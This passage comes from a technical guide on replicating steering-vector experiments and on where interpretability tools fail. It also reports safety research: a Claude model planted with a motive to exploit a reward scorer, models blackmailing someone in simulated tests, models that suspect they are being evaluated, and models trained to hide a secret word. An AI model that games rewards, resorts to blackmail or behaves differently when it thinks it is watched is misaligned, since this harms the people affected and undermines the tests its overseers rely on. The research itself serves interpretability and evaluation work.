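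Small samples can produce a low similarity on their own. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely even within one prompt type. Let M be the ratio of a typical pair's difference to the vector's length, as measured on a large sample. If two researchers each draw n independent pairs from the same source, the expected cosine similarity between their vectors is roughly

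1 / (1 + (M² − 1)/n)

If the noise in each prompt pair's activation difference is four times as large as the true mean difference (M = 4), two researchers who follow the same procedure with ten different pairs each can expect their vectors to have a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. With 250 pairs each, it rises to 0.94. A replicator can estimate this limit on agreement by splitting the prompts in half and comparing the two resulting vectors. If the halves agree closely but the original vector is very different, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, and the cause is probably a difference in the prompts, the formula or the token position.

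Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still be related. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.07 may be more than chance. However, real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make vectors for unrelated concepts look similar. Vectors for several other concepts, computed in the same way, are therefore a better baseline than random ones. A high similarity doesn't establish that the vectors capture the intended concept, because two researchers who use the same confounded prompts will get very similar confounded vectors.

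When the original vector is available, the most useful check is to steer with the original and replicated vectors in the same code, at the same norm and on the same prompts, alongside an unsteered run. If only the original works, the problem is in the extraction. If neither works, the replicator should check where and how strongly the code adds the vectors, or how it scores the output.

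## What the tools for reading activations can miss

When a replicated vector fails to steer, a natural next step is to use a general-purpose reading tool to check whether the model represents the concept at all. The logit lens turns an activation into a list of words, a sparse autoencoder into a list of labelled features, and an activation verbaliser into a written description. All three can miss a concept that the model does represent. Steering vectors are especially hard for these tools to read because they are differences between activations, while the tools mostly learn from whole activations or reuse steps designed for them.

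### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To score a token, the logit lens multiplies the entries of the normalised activation by that token's output weights and adds up the products. A direction at right angles to every token's weights doesn't change any score, so the lens can't show it. A direction almost at right angles to all of them slightly changes the scores of thousands of unrelated tokens, and the resulting token list looks like noise.

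Such directions can hold useful information until later layers convert it. That is probably why Billa's A_lin could be zero at layers where a small trained network already recovered some of the answers. The lens can also express only what single tokens can. No single token means "the user seems to be a beginner", so the lens can at best show words related to that idea.

Researchers who apply the lens to a steering vector often print only the words whose scores the vector raises most. But a vector may work mainly by lowering scores, such as those of the words that open a normal answer, and then the informative words are at the bottom of the list. Printing both ends of the list takes no extra computation.

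The tuned lens adds a trained correction. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and a vector b so that applying the output step to Ah + b, instead of h, matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If a middle layer stores a city's name in a number that the output step ignores, the logit lens won't show the name, but the fitted matrix can copy that number to where the output step uses it.

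Fitting the tuned lens helps only with information that predicts the next token. If a model's activations represent a request as harmful but the next token will be a comma either way, the fitting does nothing to preserve that information. Like any trained readout, the tuned lens can also use companion features, so it may output a word before the model has computed it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It does this in two steps:

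f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes one number for each direction in the dictionary and adds a bias to it. The function σ then sets negative results to zero, which gives the list f. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in f, then adds the results and a final bias to produce a reconstruction of h. Training makes the reconstruction resemble h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers usually label it by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it.

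A concept without its own feature can go unnoticed even if the model uses it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model favoured answers that it believed an automatic scorer would overrate, such as recipes containing chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text yielded features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting the scorer.

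### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder can misrepresent a steering vector even when its dictionary contains the right features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) identified two reasons for this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, taken from layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

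**The vector is unlike the activations used in training.** It is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases dominate the result. Mayne and colleagues showed this by running a vector of zeros through the same autoencoder. Four of the five strongest features for the zeros were also among the five strongest for the steering vector. The top feature scored 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, so the steering vector contributed only about 6.

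Making the steering vector longer doesn't remove the effect of the autoencoder's biases. The autoencoder learns these biases to cancel components that are present in ordinary activations whatever the text. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes those components from the steering vector, but the encoder still applies the biases. If the vector were ten times as long, its contribution to the top feature would rise from about 6 to about 60, but the biases would still contribute 89.

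**The autoencoder can't show negative amounts.** A steering vector contains a negative amount of any feature that is stronger on the negative prompts. This was true of 51.2 per cent of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts. The autoencoder gives these features a score of zero, as if they were irrelevant.

When a steering vector contains a negative amount of one feature, the autoencoder can also report an unrelated feature. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was active on the negative prompts and pointed almost opposite to a second feature, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The second feature was rarely active on either the positive or negative prompts, but the autoencoder reported it as part of the steering vector. Suppose the two features point along (1, 0) and (−0.82, 0.57), and the steering vector is (−2, 0). The vector's dot product is −2 with the first feature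 and 1.64 with the second. The autoencoder discards the negative value and may report the second feature, although the vector only subtracts the first.

Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the activations from the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracting the feature scores. If a feature averages 3 on the positive prompts and 8 on the negative ones, this gives −5, whereas decomposing the steering vector directly would give zero. But each comparison then includes the errors of two decompositions. Mayne and colleagues left testing the method to future work, so a replicator who uses it should check that the combination of features it produces still steers the model.

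### When a feature's label promises too much

Researchers also use the dictionary directions as steering vectors. In 2024, Anthropic reported that features from Claude 3 Sonnet had understandable meanings and could change what the model wrote. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate this on Llama 3.1 8B, using public sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers.

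The basic result held. A feature at layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and have little effect in late ones. The strength also had to suit the feature and the prompt. A coefficient of 2 was enough for the coffee feature, while the successful examples for sadness and hypothetical statements used 10 and 15. A feature for lists worked at 15 on one prompt and at 5 on another. Ronge and colleagues call their assessment of layers qualitative and present their examples as a warning against generalising, so these results don't show how often feature steering fails.

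Finding a feature with the right label at another layer isn't enough to repeat the experiment. At layer 29, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was active on the fragment "coff", including in "coffin". When they turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A replicator who moved from layer 18 to layer 29 and searched the labels for coffee could have steered a feature that tracks the letters "coff" rather than the concept of coffee.

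An inaccurate label is only one possible cause of a failure. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature may combine several human concepts, or that the steering itself may not work. Labels based on what activates a feature are also a poor guide to what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that a feature's activity on input text was a weak predictor of how well it would steer, and that its influence on the output was a better one. If a feature chosen by its label has no effect, another feature may still work.

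### How a verbaliser receives an activation

An activation verbaliser is a language model that researchers have trained to describe activations in words. It needs a prompt with a placeholder token, and software inserts the activation there. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers that answer questions about activations, such as whether a text is positive. The prompt gives the number of the source layer, one question mark for each activation, and then the question. After the verbaliser's second layer, the software changes the residual stream at each question mark:

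h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the activation to describe, h is the question mark's activation, and the double bars mean length. The rule scales v to the length of h and adds it to h.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder has two parts. A verbaliser describes an activation, and a second language model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't need activations whose meaning is already known. This verbaliser receives the activation differently:

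| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the prompt | Layer number and a question | Fixed instructions |
| Where the activation enters | After the second layer | Before the first layer |
| Effect on the placeholder's vector | Adds to it | Replaces it |
| Length of the inserted activation | Same as the placeholder's vector | One constant for every activation |
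| Source layers used in training | 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the model | One |

Getting any of these settings wrong can make a working verbaliser look useless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a copy of the original model, before any special training, produced nonsense when they inserted a middle-layer activation in place of a token's initial vector. They also report that the trained verbaliser was sensitive to the constant that sets the inserted activation's length. It may work on activations from nearby layers, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

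It is easy to insert an activation in the wrong place. If the prompt template adds a token and the code still uses the old position, the activation replaces part of the instructions, and the verbaliser describes an empty placeholder. Layer numbering can also cause confusion, because Karvonen and colleagues call the same site both "after the second transformer layer" and layer 1, counting from zero. A quick test is to insert activations from two very different texts. If the verbaliser describes both the same way, it probably isn't receiving them.

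Both methods also discard the activation's original length, so the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) enter the verbaliser as the same vector. For a steering vector, the verbaliser therefore can't show how large the difference between the two sets of prompts was. Even if the model doesn't distinguish the two sets, their difference in means will contain a little sampling noise. The software then scales that noise up to the same length as any other vector, and the verbaliser may describe it as if it were a concept.

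A steering vector may also be unlike anything in a verbaliser's training data, for the same reason that it is unlike a sparse autoencoder's training data. Karvonen and colleagues had some success using a verbaliser on differences between the activations of two models, so a verbaliser doesn't always fail on such inputs. It is still safer to also describe activations from the positive and negative prompts separately and compare the descriptions.

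### Guesses, vague answers and invented details

A verbaliser can describe an activation well without having read the concept from it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested public oracles for Qwen3 models and attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. Oracles are trained mostly to predict the words near an activation, so they can recover those words and paraphrase them. If the activation comes from "She wept at the funeral", an oracle can answer "grief" without reading any direction for sadness. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may infer something that the original model never worked out.

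Other answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pushed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an online write-up of the work, reports some signal on tasks similar to those the oracles were trained on, but little practical use on the safety tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of the question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

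Verbalisers can sometimes recover information that isn't written in the text, which is hard to explain by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Given activations from prompts that didn't mention the word, the oracle usually failed to name it, but it succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

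In natural language autoencoders, the reconstruction score seems to offer a check on the description. This score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a description can score high without being true. Training normally begins with summaries written by Claude, which teach the verbaliser to write sensible descriptions. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B this way, and another that began with descriptions Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

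| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Score before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the one with the normal start, although another Claude model still judged 99.3 per cent of its statements to be untrue of the text. Even with the normal start, training for reconstruction made the descriptions less accurate.

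The autoencoder may get most of its score from the few true parts of a description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each starting description, which covers the last token, and the autoencoder still scored 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

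The experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better: 64 per cent of its statements about a text's theme were judged plausible, but only 24 per cent of those about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them with other methods.

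Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check some of the verbaliser's descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, which supports the description's claim about the reward. But the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and they couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

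### Testing the tools on models with a known quirk

Researchers need models with known quirks to measure how often these tools miss something. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repeat false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines when discussing military matters. They used several training methods for each quirk and tuned the methods so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then applied the tools, mostly to the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's.

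The logit lens result is the total probability the lens assigned to words related to the quirk. The table shows results for three versions of OLMo2-1B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15.

| Quirk and training data | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, example conversations | 0.04% | 0.3% | 69% |
| Submarines, preferences added to the model's original training | 0.005% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
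| Italian food, preferences added to the model's original training | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

In the first model, the lens found almost nothing at layer 14 but gave an unmistakable result at layer 15. The third model's 2.4 per cent isn't a detection, so it doesn't establish the opposite trend that the model seems to show. To estimate how high scores could get by chance, Szablewski and colleagues scored models for quirks they didn't have, such as submarines for the cake models. None of the Italian-food results at layer 7 exceeded this chance level.

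No layer was best for every tool and quirk. The logit lens usually did better at later layers. Activation oracles worked at both layers 7 and 14, often much better at one than the other, but neither was consistently better. Steering revealed the Italian-food quirk better at layer 7 than at later layers, but the submarine quirk better at later layers. The Jacobian lens, a newer method that corrects for changes in how the model stores information from layer to layer, gave results that partly resembled the logit lens's because the two are identical at the last layer.

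The choice of input could matter even more than the layer. For the first model in the table, the 69 per cent at layer 15 came from applying the lens to the difference between the trained and original models' activations. When Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the trained model's activations alone, the figure fell to 0.001 per cent. Those activations mostly reflect the current text, and subtracting the original model's activations largely removes that part.

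The results also depended on which prompts supplied the activations. In a separate test of a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B, only one of 12 models scored above the noise level (0.062 against 0.057) when the prompts were unrelated to the quirk. With prompts about military topics that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models exceeded it. A model may not activate a concept until a related subject comes up, so someone replicating a result could miss the concept by reading activations from unrelated text.

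### When finding nothing is evidence of absence

How much a null result should count depends on how often the tool succeeds when the concept is there. Let s be the probability that the tool reports a concept that is present, and f the probability that it reports one that is absent. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

(1 − s) / (1 − f)

Szablewski and colleagues provide a realistic value for s, the probability that a tool detects a concept that is present. They trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The new models showed the quirk about as often as the old ones, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the models trained directly. Suppose a replicator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a concept is present, and the tool has s = 0.163 and almost no false alarms.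 A null result lowers that probability to 46 per cent. With s = 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05, it would lower it to 5 per cent.

Repeating a weak test helps less than this formula suggests. Ten null results from the same verbaliser at neighbouring tokens may all have the same cause, such as a wrongly scaled activation, so updating the odds separately for each one would exaggerate the evidence. Null results from tools with different blind spots are stronger evidence. For example, a linear probe trained on labelled prompts doesn't need the concept to have a name in the vocabulary or a feature in a dictionary.

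The best way to estimate s is to run the tool on a similar concept that is known to be present, using the same layer, token position and kind of vector. A verbaliser that can identify French text may still be unable to identify a suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how an untested null can mislead. In a simulated scenario where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. They ran the verbaliser on 50 randomly sampled tokens from each response, and its descriptions revealed this suspicion in fewer responses than the model's own words did. Random sampling could easily miss a short remark in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention the suspicion.

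The known concept has to be tested at the same layer because the tool can give different results at different layers. In the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the planted motive, a natural language autoencoder trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint described the idea of exploiting the scorer. Autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual habits. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders also failed to find the idea at later layers, which makes its absence there more believable but is not evidence against its presence near the midpoint.

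## How scoring, controls and searches over settings change the verdict

A steering experiment can produce thousands of outputs. To judge whether the vector works, researchers choose what to average, what to count as success and what to compare the results with. They also choose how many layers, positions and strengths to try before reporting one combination. Two researchers who make these choices differently can reach different verdicts, even with the same vector and code.

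### Averages that hide reversals

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They took the model's score for the answer that showed the trait, subtracted its score for the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference across seven steering strengths. A negative slope means the vector pushed the model away from the trait on that prompt.

The average slope can be positive even when many prompts have negative slopes. If six prompts out of ten have a slope of 3 and the other four have a slope of −2, the average is 1. Roughly this pattern appeared in some of the datasets where almost half of the prompts moved the wrong way. Their slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero.

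The answer labels caused part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in their contrast prompts, but the vector for a corrigibility dataset still worked better when B was the answer that showed the trait, and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when A was. Balancing the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that steering works equally well for both.

Mixed effects also make small replications unreliable. Suppose a vector has an effect of +1 on 55 per cent of prompts and −1 on the rest, so the true average is +0.1. A replicator who tests 20 random prompts will get a negative average about one time in four, and may report that the vector has the opposite effect. Publishing the effect on each prompt, or at least the share of prompts that moved each way, would let readers see that the effects are mixed.

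### Vectors that follow the letter of the answer

If the contrast prompts always use the same letter for the same answer, the vector may represent the letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. When they computed their vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so the vector from taboo to expected was also a vector from A to C.

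They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. If A now means "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", a vector that represents the meaning "expected" should steer the model towards A, while one that represents the letter C should still steer it towards C.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
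|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as before) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

These figures are averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The scale is logarithmic, so a value of 4.63 means the odds of the favoured answer are multiplied by about 100. Both explanations predict the same result with the original letters, so the 4.63 can't be used to distinguish between them. With every other assignment of letters, the vectors' effect followed the letter more than the meaning.

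The vectors probably contained some of the meaning too. Suppose a vector only raised one letter's score and lowered another's by the same amount. The shift towards the meaning, averaged over the three pairs of labels, would then be about zero in the three rows where two letters swapped places and about −1.5 in the last two. All five measured shifts are at or above those values.

The average result across models does not hold for Qwen. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, Qwen's vectors followed the meaning more than the original labelling. The vectors for Llama, Mistral and Gemma still followed the labelling more.

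The result also depended on the layer and token position. Vectors taken halfway through the models shifted answers slightly more towards the original meaning than the original letter, while those taken three quarters of the way through shifted them more towards the letter. When Gao and colleagues took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the answer options, the shift towards the original letter almost vanished.

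On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the outcome depends on the task. But the layer may explain some of the difference, because for three of the four models they steered this dataset at a layer near the middle, where the NormBank vectors had also followed the meaning.

Shuffling the letters while computing the vector should produce a smaller effect than keeping them fixed, but that smaller effect may be a better measure of the concept.

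### Choosing an option and writing an answer

Multiple-choice scores can also differ from what the model writes when it answers freely. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models scored the free answers from 0 to 10 for each trait, and their scores closely matched human ratings of 180 answers.

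Only the hallucination vector passed both the multiple-choice and free-answer tests. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no clear effect on free answers, where the average score changed by −0.13. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but raised the free-answer score by 1.11 points. The two tests used different steering strengths, so the answer format may not explain the whole disagreement. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that Rimsky and colleagues had already reported limited transfer between the formats in the 2024 paper that introduced these multiple-choice vectors.

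Researchers can also score a steering vector by how the model describes its own behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Across four models and nine ways of computing the vector, the directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A "risk-taking vector" could therefore pass on the questionnaire and fail on the task, or the reverse.

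### What a random direction controls for

A random-direction control is a better baseline than the unsteered model because random vectors can also change behaviour, and the size of the change depends on the layer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. Steering in a random direction at a strength of 16 made those events 6.6 percentage points less frequent.

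In that experiment, the choice of baseline changes whether steering towards or away from social events appears stronger. Compared with the random direction, the effects were +23.7 points for steering towards and −17.8 for steering away. Compared with no steering, the same outputs give +17.1 and −24.4. The vector clearly worked both ways, but a replicator who tested only one of them against a different baseline could get a noticeably different effect size.

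One random vector is a weak control, since another might have had a much larger effect. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays against 20 random vectors. For one model, CheXOne, the steering vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones, although some of the changes in score were large. A steering vector that is no better than a random one will still beat a single random vector half the time, but it will beat all 20 only one time in 21.

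Random vectors can also be too weak a control. A typical random direction overlaps little with the few directions along which activations vary most, and adding it may have little effect on later layers. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore compares each steering vector with two further kinds of control. The first is a random direction within the span of the eight main directions of variation. The second applies the same formula to the original contrast prompts but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which removes the consistent link to the concept.

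*SteerCheck* points out that this last control still resembles the real vector more than one might expect. Flipping the signs shrinks the part that lies along the real vector, but it also shrinks the rest. If a typical pair's difference is M times as long as the real vector, the cosine similarity between the shuffled vector and the real one will typically be at least about 1/M in size, whether positive or negative, however many pairs there are. Braun measured ratios of 2 to 4, which give values of 0.25 to 0.5. Some shuffled vectors will therefore steer towards the concept and others away from it. Their average effect should be close to zero, but the result from a single shuffled vector could be misleading.

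Many steering vectors pass strict controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested 109 combinations of model, behaviour and setting on fresh prompts. The average gain was 0.124, while three kinds of control stayed near zero: random vectors of equal length, vectors with shuffled labels, and random vectors that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The third control is especially useful because vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. However, about a quarter of the settings did not exceed the top of the control range for at least one kind of control.

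### When an unrelated vector works as well

A vector can beat random directions and still not be specific to its concept. This mattered when Anthropic used steering in safety tests. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may not behave well in real use, so Anthropic used vectors to suppress this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a document about a model's testing, in which one vector increased misaligned behaviour while other vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

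The Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, an unrelated vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for the concept of being tested. The unrelated vector came from the difference between a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom", but when steered towards "top" it never did and often wrote that it was being evaluated.

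Opposite effects from opposite signs do not necessarily show that the vector means something. For a small strength α, the change in any behaviour is roughly proportional to α, so a vector that makes blackmail more likely at +α will make it less likely at −α. This is true of any vector that is not at right angles to the direction that affects blackmail. A vector computed from a single pair of sentences contains everything the model processes differently in the two, and the team added its vectors at every layer.

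Smith's summary suggests that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as baselines because they aren't neutral. This is a strange conclusion, because controls are meant to reveal effects like this one. It would be better to compute vectors from many unrelated pairs and check whether the vector that represents being tested stands out. The GLM-5 result doesn't show that Anthropic's finding was wrong, because the models differ and random vectors are a different control from vectors built from unrelated contrasts. According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behaviour under testing.

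Vectors for related concepts can have similar effects. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy vectors increased its awareness of being evaluated about as much as steering it with scheming vectors did. Someone who had tested only the scheming vectors might have concluded that scheming was specifically linked to recognising tests.

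### Separating prompts with an untrained network

To test a claim about reading a concept, researchers can run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Maruyama and Pace did something close to this with 39 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of its training to the finished chat model. For each version, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations for harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. They then measured how well the resulting direction separated new prompts from the same two datasets.

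The directions separated the prompts very well even near the start of training, when the model could not have learned anything about harm. This is possible because each token starts with its own vector, even if that vector is random. If some words appear mostly in the harmful prompts, the average activations of the two sets will differ.

Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts. For some kinds of harm, the probability that an early direction would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to 1. The untrained network came close to chance only on test sets whose harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones. Rewording those harmless prompts changed their structure, and the early directions again separated the sets better than they should have.

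The directions from the earliest versions also failed to steer the finished chat model. They tended to produce incoherent text, and they still didn't reliably control refusal after rescaling. Directions from later in training had modest effects, and those from the chat stages had strong ones. This fits the view that the early directions represented only words and sentence structure, but training also changes what each number in an activation means, so even a good direction from an early version might fail in the finished model.

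Testing an untrained copy of a network, with random weights, can also help explain why one layer seems special. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that process electrical recordings of brain activity. In one case, a middle layer scored 0.202 higher than the final output. The untrained copy showed the same pattern, so the advantage came from the network's design, not from training.

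### Searching 160 settings

Suppose a researcher tests a useless vector at every combination of 32 layers and five token positions, using a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. On average, 8 of the 160 combinations will pass. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.97 per cent.

Results from neighbouring layers aren't independent, because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream. An accidental difference between two sets of prompts at layer 14 will usually still be there at layer 15. In an extreme case, all 32 layers at a given position would pass or fail together. The average number of false positives would still be 8, but 77 per cent of sweeps would have none and the rest would have at least 32. A run of neighbouring layers that all show the effect can therefore look like repeated confirmation when it reflects a single accidental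 difference.

Searching also exaggerates the size of an effect. If the true effect is zero everywhere and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the best of 160 independent settings will show an effect of about 0.13 on average. Dependence between layers reduces this figure but doesn't remove the bias. If the authors chose the setting and measured its effect on the same data, a replicator who tests that setting on new prompts should expect a smaller effect than the paper reported.

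*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* found that choosing the layer on the test data instead of on separate data inflated the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the final output when the researchers chose the layer on the test data, but did worse when they chose it on separate data.

The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and report its effect on another. Tan and colleagues used 40 per cent of each dataset to compute the vector, 10 per cent to choose settings and 50 per cent for the final test. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for their probes by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice could not favour their test sets. The second set of prompts has to differ in substance from the first, since near-copies would share its chance features. Any random-direction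 control should go through the same search, or the steering vector at its best setting will be compared with a control at an arbitrary one.

When there isn't enough data to split, researchers can correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of settings tested, here 160. This guards against false positives but makes real effects easy to miss. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold would have only about a 21 per cent chance at the corrected one. A replicator who swept 160 settings, applied this correction and found nothing would therefore have weak evidence against an effect of that size. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels of the contrast prompts, repeat the whole sweep and record the largest effect at any setting. Doing this many times shows how large the best result tends to be by chance.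 It also accounts for the dependence between layers, because the shuffled sweeps have the same dependence.

Statistical corrections can change which layer a paper reports. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched for the layers where a language model uses combinations of demographic attributes. In three cases, the layer with the largest average effect failed the corrected test, while a layer with a smaller but steadier effect passed. For race and religion, layer 7 failed with an effect of 0.0030, while layer 1 passed with an effect of 0.0010. Because the researchers first noticed layer 1 in this same search, they treat its role as a hypothesis to test in another model.

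Some search over settings is needed, because a single setting can badly underestimate an ability. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a model correctly located an injected vector 37.7 per cent of the time at one setting. When the researchers chose the setting for this task on two random seeds and scored it on a third, the model was correct 89.6 per cent of the time.

### When reasonable analyses disagree

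A search over layers and positions is usually visible in a paper, but researchers also choose prompts, metrics and cut-offs without describing these choices as a search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a behaviour. The study didn't test steering vectors, so its percentages don't apply to them, but researchers in both areas try to find where in a model something happens.

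Mahale tested the small model GPT-2 on a single task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 analyses by combining different published options for finding a circuit, removing components, scoring the result and deciding how many connections to keep. Of the 7,561 analyses that yielded a circuit, 47.9 per cent attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, 43.6 per cent to late layers and 8.5 per cent to middle layers.

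Two analyses picked at random disagreed about the layers 57 per cent of the time. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and it fell to 27 per cent among analyses that kept the same number of connections. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38 per cent of the time, so the methods found some real structure, but not enough to settle where the behaviour takes place. The overall shares also depend on which analyses passed Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit's size. The rule rejected most of the circuits found with three of the four scoring metrics, so the fourth metric supplied 52 per cent of those that remained.

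The rate of disagreement was 73.2 per cent for fuller descriptions, which included the circuit's size as well as its layers. Using the same metric throughout lowered it to 59.4 per cent. Using the same random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Rerunning one analysis with several seeds would therefore have made the result look far more stable than it was.

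## Repeating a result in another model

The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 31 is at the end of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, but only about two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B, which has 46. Hollowell (2026) mentions this problem in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* because that study of Gemma and an earlier study of emotion in Llama both present results from "layer 31".

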